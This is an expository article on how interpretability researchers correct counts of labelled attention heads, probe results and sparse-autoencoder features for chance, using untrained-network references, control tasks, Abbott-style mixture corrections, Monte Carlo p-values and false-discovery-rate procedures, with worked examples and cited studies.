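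Comparing a trained transformer with a random one measures what the language model's training adds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead measures what the autoencoder's training adds. It keeps the trained language model and fixes the autoencoder's encoder or decoder at or near random values. The tests cover two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with three seeds for each condition. Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more of the variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at predicting a property from a single feature in only 21 of 30, and on a test of editing the model's behaviour in 20 of 30. A comparison with three seeds can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons do not show that random parts work equally well.

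### Randomising the answers instead of the weights

For a fitted probe, a researcher can leave the network alone and randomise the answers that the probe learns to predict. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a version of this for language. In their control task for parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

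selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe had 97.2 per cent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

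Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identities being easier for a probe to read there.

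They present control tasks as a complement to random networks. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that the two can lead to opposite conclusions. Their prompting probe keeps GPT-2 Small's weights fixed and trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make the model output the correct tag. They compared it with a logistic regression probe and a probe with a hidden layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with differences in percentage points in the last two columns.

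| Probe | Trained network, real tags | Trained network, random tags | Untrained network, real tags | Selectivity | Trained minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 81.1 |
| Hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 24.4 | 46.1 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 40.8 | 50.7 |

The prompting probe ranks worst of the three by selectivity, but best by a wide margin when the comparison is with an untrained network. To find out why, Li and colleagues ran the control task on the untrained network too. The prompting probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent, and the other two probes also did much worse. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. A trained network can make word identities easier to use, which raises accuracy on the control task and so lowers selectivity.

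The untrained network is not a neutral reference here either. The prompting probe works through the model's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that random layers may prevent the prefix from learning the task. If so, the untrained network's score of 13.1 per cent is low because the probe needs a working network, and the 81-point difference overstates how much grammatical information training added.

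Randomised answers can also be too easy to beat. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied physics-informed neural networks, small networks that learn to output the solution of a differential equation at any point in space and time. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features whose activations followed physical quantities, such as the steepness of a wave. A shuffle test compared each real correlation with those found after moving the quantity's values to random points, and every quantity passed by more than five standard deviations.

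The test was easy to pass because shuffling destroys smoothness. Nearby points have similar values in the physical quantity and in the activations of any network of this kind, trained or not, and two smooth patterns often correlate by accident. The study evaluated features on 4,000 points. If these were independent, the correlation between a feature and an unrelated quantity would have a standard deviation of about 1/√4,000 = 0.016, so a correlation of only 0.08 would be five standard deviations from zero. Text can cause a similar problem, because neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. Shuffling topics between individual tokens would break up these runs of same-topic tokens and make the test too easy, while shuffling them between whole documents would preserve the runs.

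Patil and colleagues instead compared each trained network with 5 untrained networks and 15 or 18 networks trained on other equations. A score had to exceed the 95th percentile of the scores from these null networks. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, a linear probe explained 66 per cent of the variance in the diffusion term, compared with a 95th percentile of 8 per cent for the null networks. Most of the null networks were also trained, so this comparison tests whether the result depends on training on one particular equation.

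### A matched reference is not a chance level

When a researcher shuffles the answers, any link between them and the network's activations is accidental. The resulting probe scores form a null distribution called a permutation null. An untrained network provides a different reference because its activations can contain real information about the input.

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, makes this distinction in a study of brain recordings. Parra trained 25 models with GPT-2 Small's architecture, five on simple English stories and 20 on computer code in various forms, then measured how well their activations predicted brain activity in people reading or listening to language. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so a model with no relevant information should score about 0. The table gives average scores for two of the datasets.

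| Dataset | Random weights | Code | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 sentences, six readers | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 sentences, average of five readers | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |

The random networks scored well above 0 on the second dataset, and the models trained on code scored no higher. Parra calls the random networks "a matched reference, not a permutation null". They share the trained models' architecture and tokeniser, and the researcher fits the same kind of probe to their activations. The comparison therefore measures what training adds beyond the contributions of the architecture, tokeniser and probe.

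The same applies to labels on attention heads. When an untrained head passes a previous-token test by attending evenly over a short sentence, its label is false only if it is taken to mean that the head learned this behaviour. The reference rate therefore includes labels that result from the architecture and the input as well as from luck.

### How many untrained networks are available?

A step-0 checkpoint is a single random draw. If each of a model's 144 heads independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting a label at initialisation, the expected number of labels would be 7.2, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One checkpoint could easily have 4 labels or 11. Several draws give a more reliable estimate of the average and also show how much the number varies.

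Parra's results show that having only a few random networks can make it hard to establish a significant difference. On the 243 sentences, the English models scored 0.057 higher than the random networks and 0.053 higher than the code models. After correction for twelve tests, the difference from the code models was significant (p < 0.001), but the larger difference from the random networks was not (p = 0.145). There were 20 code models and only three random networks. All five English models scored higher than all three random networks, which gives a p-value of 0.036 on a rank test, the lowest possible with groups of five and three. With ten networks in each group, the lowest possible value would be about 0.00001.

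The original Pythia family has one training run for each model size, and so one step-0 checkpoint. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs for each of the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each new run has its own initialisation and training data order, so researchers now have ten untrained networks at each of these sizes. *PolyPythias* used the step-0 checkpoints as the random baseline for its linguistic probes.

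For the 160-million-parameter model, the release also includes three runs that vary only the initial weights and three that vary only the data. The latter three should start from the same weights, so their step-0 checkpoints would not count as additional draws of the initial weights. The ten full runs also provide ten trained models, so researchers can measure variation among trained networks as well as untrained ones. Two of the runs at 410 million parameters were unstable and performed worse than the others, so they could distort an average over trained models, although their step-0 checkpoints predate the instability.

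Larger Pythia models have only one step-0 checkpoint each, and many other released models, such as OLMo 1B and OLMoE, have none. Researchers who know how a model was initialised can generate as many untrained networks as they need, and most of the compute goes to running the probe on them. If the initialisation is unknown, they can still use variance-matched or shuffled weights.

### Matching the reference to the claim

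The step-0 checkpoint and fresh draws are the most direct references for a claim about how many labels training produced. A variance-matched network is a useful second check. If its rate is very different from theirs, the count depends partly on the size of the weights. The other references suit narrower claims.

| Reference | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | Architecture and the model's own starting weights | Which components already had the label before training? |
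| Fresh draws | Architecture and initialisation rule | How many labels does an untrained network of this design get, and how much does the number vary? |
| Variance-matched weights | Architecture and size of the trained weights | Does the label depend on how the weights are arranged, or only on their size? |
| Variance-matched weights with trained embeddings | The above, plus the trained token vectors | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
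| Shuffled trained weights | Exact values of the trained weights | Does the label depend on where those values are in the network? |
| Trained model with noise inputs | All the trained layers | What score does the procedure give when words have no consistent vectors? |
| Autoencoder with random parts | The trained model and its inputs | Does the autoencoder need to learn its features? |
| Control task | The trained model and its inputs | How well can the probe memorise arbitrary answers? |
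| Networks trained on another task | Architecture and training in general | Does the result depend on this particular task? |

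## How is the chance rate removed?

Researchers can use results from the trained model and several untrained networks to correct the total number of labels. They can either subtract the reference rate or solve an equation for the share of components that perform the behaviour. They can also change which components keep their labels by raising the threshold or testing each component separately.

### Running the same test on both networks

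All of these corrections need the same measurements:

1. Choose the inputs, the probe, the threshold and the kind of untrained network before looking at any scores. If a researcher adjusts the threshold until the expected heads pass, the procedure favours the trained model.
2. Run the procedure on the trained model and record the raw rate.
3. Run it unchanged on several untrained networks, with the same tokens, input lengths and thresholds. A fitted probe needs fresh training on each network, with the same examples and the same method of choosing its settings.
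4. Average the untrained networks' rates to get the reference rate, and record how much they vary.
5. Report the corrected result with the raw rate, the reference rate, the number of untrained networks and a margin of error.

A constructed example shows how the corrections differ. A model has 144 attention heads, and a head gets a label if it scores above 0.20 on a fixed measure. After training, 60 heads pass. In ten untrained networks of the same design, an average of 26 heads pass. The raw rate is therefore 41.7 per cent and the reference rate 18.1 per cent. A researcher could make the same calculations for Pythia 160M, which also has 144 heads and has ten step-0 checkpoints, counting the runs that van der Wal and colleagues added.

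### Subtracting the reference rate

The simplest correction is the excess rate, which is the raw rate minus the reference rate. Here it is 41.7 − 18.1 = 23.6 percentage points, or 60 − 26 = 34 heads.

The trained model has 34 more labelled heads than an untrained network of the same design has on average. That comparison needs no further assumptions, but 34 is probably too low as an estimate of how many heads perform the behaviour. The reference count of 26 comes from networks in which all 144 heads could get a false label. In the trained model, only the heads that do not perform the behaviour can get one, so there should be fewer than 26 false labels.

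### Solving for the share that performs the behaviour

Suppose that a share p of the heads perform the behaviour, and that all of them pass the test. The remaining heads do not perform it, but a fraction f of them pass anyway. This fraction is the false-label rate. The raw rate is then

raw = p + (1 − p)f.

Subtracting f from both sides gives raw − f = p(1 − f), and dividing by 1 − f gives the mixture correction:

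p = (raw − f) ÷ (1 − f).

Researchers cannot measure f directly in the trained model, because they would have to know which heads do not perform the behaviour. Instead, they assume that f equals the reference rate, meaning that non-performing heads in the trained model pass the test as often as untrained heads do. Training can make this assumption false by changing how non-performing heads distribute their attention.

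In the example, p = (60 − 26) ÷ (144 − 26) = 34 ÷ 118 = 28.8 per cent, or about 41.5 of the 144 heads. The other 102.5 heads pass at the chance rate of 18.1 per cent, which gives about 18.5 false labels. The two groups add up to the 60 heads that passed.

The estimate is 7.5 heads higher than the result of subtraction because subtraction removes some heads that do perform the behaviour, along with the false labels. Of the 41.5 performing heads, 18.1 per cent, or 7.5 heads, would have passed by chance even if they had not learned the behaviour.

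The estimated number of performing heads is sensitive to f, the false-label rate. With the same 60 labels, the estimate would be 50.7 if the true rate were 10 per cent and only 24 if it were 30 per cent.

The same formula was used in insecticide research in the 1920s. Researchers who test insecticides need to know how many insects the poison killed, but some insects in any batch would have died without it. Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, derives the formula with f as the death rate among untreated insects. It is known as Abbott's formula after a 1925 paper, although Finney notes that Tattersfield and Morris used it a year earlier. In one of Finney's examples, a spray containing no poison affected 21 of 129 grain beetles, and Finney took the natural rate to be 17 per cent. A weak dose of the plant poison derris affected 46 per cent of another batch. The corrected figure is (0.46 − 0.17)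 ÷ (1 − 0.17) = 34.9 per cent, whereas subtraction alone gives 29 points. Finney's derivation assumes that the two causes of death act independently.

The calculation can also be done from the heads that fail the test. In the example, 84 heads fail. If non-performing heads fail at a rate of 118 in 144, there must be 84 ÷ (118/144) = 102.5 of them. Statisticians who test many possible effects use the same reasoning to estimate how many aren't real, by counting the unremarkable results. *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* describes this as Storey's approach and notes that it overestimates that number when some real effects also give unremarkable results.

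The same bias affects heads, because some performing heads may fail the test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a more general formula that epidemiologists use when a medical test misses some real cases:

p = (raw − f) ÷ (s − f),

where s is the test's sensitivity, or in this setting the share of performing heads that pass. If s is 1, this is the mixture correction. If s is 0.8, the estimate for the example rises from 41.5 to 54.9 heads. If s equals f, the formula has no answer, because performing and non-performing heads pass equally often and the labels carry no information.

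Untrained networks provide an estimate of f but not of s. Estimating s requires a set of heads known from other evidence, such as the effect of switching them off, to perform the behaviour. Without such a set, the mixture correction gives an estimated lower bound on the number of heads that perform the behaviour, if the assumption about f holds.

### How uncertain is the corrected count?

If the heads are independent, the number that pass in a single untrained network has a standard deviation of

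√(144 × 0.181 × 0.819) = 4.6 heads.

A single untrained network could easily have 17 labelled heads or 35. Subtraction would then give between 25 and 43 heads, and the mixture correction between 33 and 49. Averaging over ten untrained networks reduces the standard error of the reference count to 4.6 ÷ √10 = 1.5 heads.

Heads in one network are probably not independent, though. A correlation of only 0.02 between the labels of any two heads would nearly double the standard deviation for one network, to 9.1 heads. A researcher with ten networks can avoid assuming independence by calculating the standard deviation of the ten counts and dividing it by √10.

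Using more untrained networks does not remove all the uncertainty. Even if a researcher knew that f was exactly 18.1 per cent, the number of false labels in this trained model would still depend on chance. With 102.5 non-performing heads, the expected number is 18.5, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The table shows how this variation affects the mixture estimate of 41.5 heads, again assuming independent heads.

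| Untrained networks | Standard error of the mixture estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 heads |
| 10 | 4.9 heads |
| Unlimited | 4.8 heads |

With ten networks, a rough 95 per cent interval for the number of performing heads is 32 to 51. Adding more networks would hardly narrow it, but would still help with the other corrections.

A corrected rate is less certain than a raw one, and researchers in other fields have often overlooked this. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, found that insecticide researchers usually corrected the death rate but kept the variance of the uncorrected rate, which made their results look more reliable than they were. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) had a positive rapid test for HIV. Correcting for the test's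 errors lowered the estimate to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error arose because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

The usual formula for the standard error relies on a normal approximation, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the resulting intervals perform poorly. Edwards and colleagues mention an alternative, the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of both sets of data. For untrained networks, a researcher should resample whole networks, because resampling individual heads would treat them as independent.

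A correction can also give a negative number. If only 20 trained heads had passed, the mixture correction would give (20 − 26) ÷ 118 = −5.1 per cent. This may be due to chance, or the reference rate may not apply to the trained model. Finney keeps negative values when they contribute to a larger analysis, even though a negative death rate has no meaning. The same reasoning applies when averaging over several behaviours, because replacing negative results with zero would bias the average upwards.

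### Which of the labels are false?

The mixture correction estimates that 18.5 of the 60 labels are false, but it does not identify which ones. It uses only the number of heads that pass, so it cannot distinguish a head that barely passes from one with a very high score. Subtraction has the same limitation, so a researcher who reports 34 heads after subtraction cannot list them.

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, gives an example in which the estimated number of genes related to a disease is much larger than the number that can be reliably identified. The data record the activity of 6,033 genes in 50 healthy men and 52 men with prostate cancer. Efron estimated that 93 per cent of the genes were unrelated to the disease, which leaves about 422 that were related. Only 51 genes had scores extreme enough for the chance of a false finding to be 20 per cent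 or less. Most of the other related genes had scores at which unrelated genes were more common, so a list that included them would also have included many false findings.

Efron's method compares the number of results observed in a narrow range of scores with the number expected by chance. In one range of 17 genes, chance alone would have produced 2.68, so about 16 per cent of the 17 were probably false findings. Researchers can do the same with heads, as the table shows for the constructed example, divided into three ranges. The estimated number of false labels in each range is the untrained average multiplied by 0.712, the estimated share of trained heads that do not perform the behaviour.

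| Score | Trained heads | Untrained heads (average) | Estimated false labels | Share of labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 20 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 71% |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 33% |
| Above 0.40 | 30 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3% |

A head that scores 0.25 therefore probably has a false label, while one that scores 0.45 very probably has a correct one. These probabilities are averages for each range, so without other evidence, a researcher has to give all 20 heads in the lowest range the same 71 per cent chance of having a false label.

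### Raising the threshold

If most of the false labels are in the lowest range, a researcher can remove them by raising the threshold, using the scores from untrained networks to choose the new value. In the example, ten untrained networks with 144 heads each provide 1,440 scores, and about 1 per cent of these are above 0.40. With 0.40, the 99th percentile, as the threshold, about 1.4 of the 144 heads in an untrained network would pass by chance.

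In the trained model, 30 heads pass the new threshold, and probably only about one of them passes by chance. Unlike a corrected count, this identifies specific heads. But the mixture correction estimated 41.5 performing heads, so 12 or 13 with moderate scores have probably lost their labels. This may not matter for a study that needs a few reliable examples, but it could distort a comparison of how many heads perform a behaviour in two models, because one model's performing heads may have weaker scores and lose their labels more often.

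Each behaviour needs its own threshold, and false labels still add up across behaviours. If each test has a 1 per cent false-positive rate, testing for six behaviours would give an average of about 8.6 false labels across 144 heads that performed none of them.

The threshold is an estimate, so the real false-positive rate can differ from the intended one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how large the difference can be when a researcher sets the threshold from a limited set of reference scores. With 1,440 independent scores and an intended rate of 1 per cent, the real rate is between about 0.5 and 1.5 per cent in most cases. With the 144 scores of a single untrained network, the threshold is the highest score, and the real rate has a 24 per cent chance of being above 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of being above 2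 per cent.

### Testing each component

An untrained head's typical score may depend on its layer. Researchers can therefore compare each trained head with the heads in the same position in the untrained networks, instead of applying one threshold to all heads.

One way is to subtract the average untrained score from the head's score and divide the result by the standard deviation of the untrained scores, which gives a z-score. In the example, if the untrained scores for one position have an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.09, a trained head that scores 0.45 has a z-score of (0.45 − 0.12) / 0.09, or 3.7. The z-score is a useful measure of the size of the difference, but turning it into a probability requires knowing how often untrained heads have extreme scores. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only 0.1 per cent would be above 0.40, but in the example 1 per cent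 of all untrained scores are above it.

The Monte Carlo test avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later revised) recommends the test for interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis with no correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond.

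To apply the test to one component, a researcher scores it in the trained model, scores its counterpart in B untrained networks, and calculates

p = (1 + number of untrained scores at least as high) ÷ (B + 1).

If the component's trained score came from the same distribution as its untrained scores, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5 per cent, for any number of untrained networks.

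Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why the formula adds 1 in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If a trained head is no different from its untrained counterparts, its score and the B untrained scores are B + 1 draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The trained head therefore scores highest with probability 1 ÷ (B + 1). When it does, its p-value without the added 1 would be 0, wrongly suggesting that the result could never happen by chance.

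This error is small for one test but serious for many. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes unrelated to a disease, with 1,000 random comparisons for each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of 0. A correction for multiple tests would not remove them, since 0 is below any threshold. With 144 non-performing heads and ten untrained networks, about 13 heads would also get a p-value of 0.

### Three experiments with probes

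*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the test on probes fitted to whole layers instead of single heads. Each of its three experiments compares a trained model with 100 randomised versions of it.

The first uses BERT, an early language model from Google, and 1,000 film reviews from IMDb. At each layer, a linear probe predicted whether a review was positive from the average of its token vectors. The probes on all the trained layers did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the randomised networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the gap between the trained and randomised networks grew in the later layers and a larger sample might have made it significant.

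In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences, again from BERT's layers. Probes on every layer did better than a rule that always chose the most common tag. Only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on randomised networks, and the differences were much smaller. The paper cautions that the other layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of which was already in the token vectors.

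In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names. For comparison, the researchers kept the trained embeddings but randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location, far more than guessing would, and the output of the random layers explained about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than probes on the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Most of the geographical information was therefore already in the embeddings, but the trained layers preserved or added some that the random layers lacked.

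In the third result, the z-score makes the evidence look much stronger than the p-value does. Even with a z-score of 25, a p-value based on 100 randomised networks cannot be lower than 1 ÷ 101 = 0.0099. This is too high for a Bonferroni correction across the 12 layers of BERT or Pythia 160M, which requires a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 12 = 0.0042.

### How many untrained networks does the test need?

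With B untrained networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (B + 1), so ten networks cannot give a p-value below 0.091. This limit also applies to the total count. If 60 trained heads pass and none of the ten untrained networks has as many, the p-value for the count is 0.091, even though 60 is more than seven standard deviations above the untrained average of 26. A test at the 5 per cent level needs at least 19 untrained networks, and 20 give a minimum of 0.048.

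Using more networks also makes the p-value more stable. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a study of protein structures that uses the same formula, calculates that a p-value near 0.05 needs about 1,900 random draws to have a standard error of 0.005. With 100 draws, the standard error is about 0.02.

Testing many components requires far more untrained networks. For 144 heads and six behaviours, the Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 864, which gives 0.000058. To reach this level, a head would have to score higher than the chance reference in every one of at least 17,279 untrained networks. Running that many takes a lot of compute for a small model and is usually impractical for a large one.

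Researchers can get more reference scores from each untrained network by pooling, which means comparing a trained head with the untrained heads in every position. The formula stays the same, but B is now the number of untrained scores. Ten networks provide 1,440 scores, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.0007. The table shows how many networks a Bonferroni correction at the 5 per cent level requires.

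| Tests | Networks needed without pooling | Networks needed with pooling across 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head, 1 behaviour | 19 | 1 |
| 144 heads, 1 behaviour | 2,879 | 20 |
| 144 heads, 6 behaviours | 17,279 | 120 |

Pooling also requires assuming that all untrained heads have the same distribution of scores. This is reasonable within a layer, because the heads have the same inputs and developers usually initialise them in the same way. It is less certain across layers, because a first-layer head receives separate token vectors, while a head in a later layer receives vectors that earlier attention has mixed.

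In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of untrained heads in the first six layers pass a threshold, and none in the last six do. The pooled rate of 5 per cent gives the right number of false labels for the whole network, but it is too low for early heads, which would get too many false labels, and too high for late heads, which might go unlabelled even if they perform the behaviour. Pooling within each layer is a compromise. With 12 heads per layer and ten untrained networks, each head is compared with 120 untrained scores, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.008.

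Genetics researchers also choose between pooled and separate null distributions. *Gene set enrichment analysis for non-monotone association and multiple experimental categories* reports that researchers usually use 1,000 random comparisons for a pooled distribution and 10,000 for separate ones. It describes separate distributions as preferable when computing resources allow, because the pooling assumption does not always hold. But 1,000 comparisons can be too few for separate distributions. With that number, the estimated false discovery rate for one set of genes ranged from 0.09 to 0.38, depending on the random seed.

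### Limiting the share of false labels

Researchers who can accept a few false labels can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of labels that are false, instead of using the Bonferroni correction. *A statistical method for the conservative adjustment of false discovery rate (q-value)* approximates this rate by dividing the expected number of false positives by the number of positives. At the original threshold of 0.20, the example has 18.5 expected false labels among 60, or 31 per cent. Cautiously assuming that no head performs the behaviour would raise the expected number to 26 and the estimate to 43 per cent.

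The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same idea to choose a threshold. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 5 per cent across m tests, a researcher

1. sorts the p-values from lowest to highest;
2. compares the k-th lowest with 0.05 × k ÷ m, for every k;
3. finds the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than this limit, and labels the k components with the lowest p-values.

In the example, 30 trained heads score above 0.40, and 14 of the 1,440 pooled untrained scores are also above 0.40. The 30th-highest trained head therefore has a p-value of at most 15 ÷ 1,441 = 0.01041. The limit for k = 30 is 0.05 × 30 ÷ 144 = 0.01042, so the procedure labels at least these 30 heads. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.00035, which is lower than any head can get with ten untrained networks.

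The procedure is far less useful without pooling. With 20 untrained networks and a separate test for each position, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, and the limit doesn't reach that level until k = 138. The procedure would therefore label no heads unless at least 138 of the 144 beat all their untrained counterparts.

Pooling also makes the p-values depend on one another. If the untrained scores happen to be unusually low, the p-values of all the trained heads will be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, as long as the scores of non-performing components are independent and have the same distribution as the reference scores. Some other methods fail. For example, Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test of whether there is any effect, can give a false alarm 20.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent when there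 are three times as many tests as reference scores.

Their guarantee holds only on average over many possible reference sets, so a researcher with one unlucky set could have a higher false discovery rate. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter method that protects most individual researchers but misses more real effects. With 1,000 reference scores and protection for 90 per cent of researchers, this method raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

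Heads in one network are not independent, so neither guarantee strictly applies to them. Efron simulated the effect of correlation with 3,000 test results, of which 2,700 were false leads. When the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure was set to a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the actual rate averaged 9.1 per cent. But the rate in individual simulations depended strongly on whether correlation had spread the false leads' scores more or less widely than expected.

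The choice of null distribution can matter even more than the choice of procedure. Efron applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to two genetic studies, first with the standard theoretical null and then with one fitted to the bulk of the observed scores. Switching to the fitted null reduced the number of discoveries from 107 to 0 in a breast cancer study and increased it from 22 to 180 in an HIV study.

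*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) had a similar difficulty when it looked for heads in video-generating models whose attention changed course during training. Its null distribution was a statistical model of random drift between checkpoints, not an untrained network. In the four main training runs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure alone kept between 226 and 496 heads, and further conditions reduced this to between 16 and 75. The researchers found signs that their test rejected the null hypothesis too often, so they used the p-values only to select candidates and based their conclusions on the size of the changes and whether these recurred in other runs.

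## How much do published counts change?

No published study appears to subtract a step-0 rate from head labels across several behaviours. But several have run the same labelling procedure on a trained model and on some random reference, usually to justify a threshold, and their results show how much a correction would remove. In some studies it would remove almost nothing, while in others the random reference does nearly as well as the trained model.

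### Strict tests on attention heads

*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) looks for heads in GPT-2 Small that check whether a token has already appeared in the text. It calls them Bloom filter heads, after a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. A head gets the label if its attention to a repeated token is more than three times its baseline attention. Four of the 144 heads pass, with ratios between 51 and 146, and the next highest ratio is 2.7. A randomly initialised model with the same architecture has no such heads, so subtracting its count from the published one still leaves four.

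Further tests showed that one of the four labels was still wrong, because head 3.0 attends to earlier text in general. This reduced the count to three. Comparison with an untrained network could not have revealed the error, because the head learned its attention pattern in training.

The paper also compares the four labelled heads with 10,000 random groups of four heads from the trained model, none of which had as high an average ratio. This test adds little because the labelled heads are the four with the highest ratios, so no other group could have a higher average. The top four heads of an untrained network would also pass.

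Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, labelled many more heads, and did it from the weights alone. Their method, MAPS, tests whether a head maps words to related words, such as countries to their capitals. It has four steps:

1. Multiply the head's output weights W by the model's token embeddings E and its output matrix U, giving M = EWU. Each entry of M measures how strongly the head promotes one token when it reads another.
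2. Collect word pairs that share a relation, such as *Bulgaria* and *Sofia*.
3. Calculate the share of pairs in which the second word is among the tokens that the head promotes most when it reads the first. For most relations in GPT-2 XL, this means the top ten tokens.
4. Label the head if the share is at least 15 per cent.

Elhelo and Geva applied this to six models and up to 20 relations. For the reference, they kept the trained embeddings but replaced each head's matrix W with random numbers from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of that layer's trained matrices. In five of the models, no random matrix got a label. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices got labels, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads, so a correction would remove about 2 per cent of the labels.

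A random matrix would rarely pass this test by luck alone. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a particular word has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in a random top ten. For GPT-2 XL, a head needs to get seven of the 43 usable country-capital pairs right. The five random matrices that passed may have benefited from the trained embeddings. Related words have similar embeddings, so a random matrix promotes similar tokens for all of them. If many pairs have the same answer, as plural nouns do with *they*, a single lucky match can count many times.

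The reference count is low partly because of how Elhelo and Geva chose the threshold. They tried several values and compared them with random heads before choosing 15 per cent, though they note that the results would also have justified a lower threshold.

Their random matrices also lack the low rank of real heads. A head in GPT-2 XL passes information through only 64 dimensions, so its 1,600-by-1,600 matrix W has a rank of at most 64. A matrix of independent random numbers almost certainly has the full rank of 1,600. A researcher could preserve the limit by randomising the two smaller matrices whose product is W, which might give a different reference rate.

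The correction hardly affects the paper's claim that heads have several roles. In GPT-2 XL, 38 per cent of the labelled heads, or about 95, implemented relations from more than one category, such as knowledge and grammar. Only five random matrices had any label, so at most five could have had labels from more than one category.

### When average scores and counts disagree

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested single entries, or dimensions, of the vector that a language model passes from layer to layer. They ignored the size of each entry and used only its sign. For 175 concepts, such as animals or currencies, they listed 50 words each and scored every dimension by

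score = ½ + ½ × |p − q|,

where p is the share of the concept's words for which the dimension is positive and q is the share for the rest of the vocabulary. A dimension that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and one that does not separate them at all scores 0.5. A concept counts as discoverable if its best dimension scores at least 0.75. The label therefore belongs to a concept, whereas in the studies of heads it belongs to a component.

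The researchers repeated the procedure on three of their models with random weights, using one seed for each. The average scores in the table are for each concept's best dimension.

| Model | Average score after training | Average score with random weights | Discoverable with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

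The random networks' average scores are 76 to 80 per cent of the trained models', but the random networks have almost no discoverable concepts. The two results differ because chance alone produces scores well above zero. With 50 words, a dimension's score has a standard deviation of about 0.035 by chance. Qwen's vector has 2,560 dimensions, and the best of that many independent dimensions would score about 0.63, or 3.7 standard deviations above 0.5. The random networks' averages for Qwen and Gemma are therefore no better than chance.

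The threshold of 0.75 is seven standard deviations above 0.5, so this kind of luck almost never produces a score that high. With a threshold of 0.60, probably about half of the concepts would have passed in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, and more in Mistral. The averages would have stayed the same, but the reference count would have been much higher.

Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the random networks' remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings, which they say are stronger in Mistral because of its smaller vocabulary. But if the embeddings are random too, related words have no more in common than unrelated ones. Shorter word lists could also explain Mistral's 11 concepts. A smaller vocabulary contains fewer whole words as single tokens, and a short list is easier to separate by chance. With 25 words instead of 50, the best of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would average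 about 0.69 by chance, close to the 0.679 in the table.

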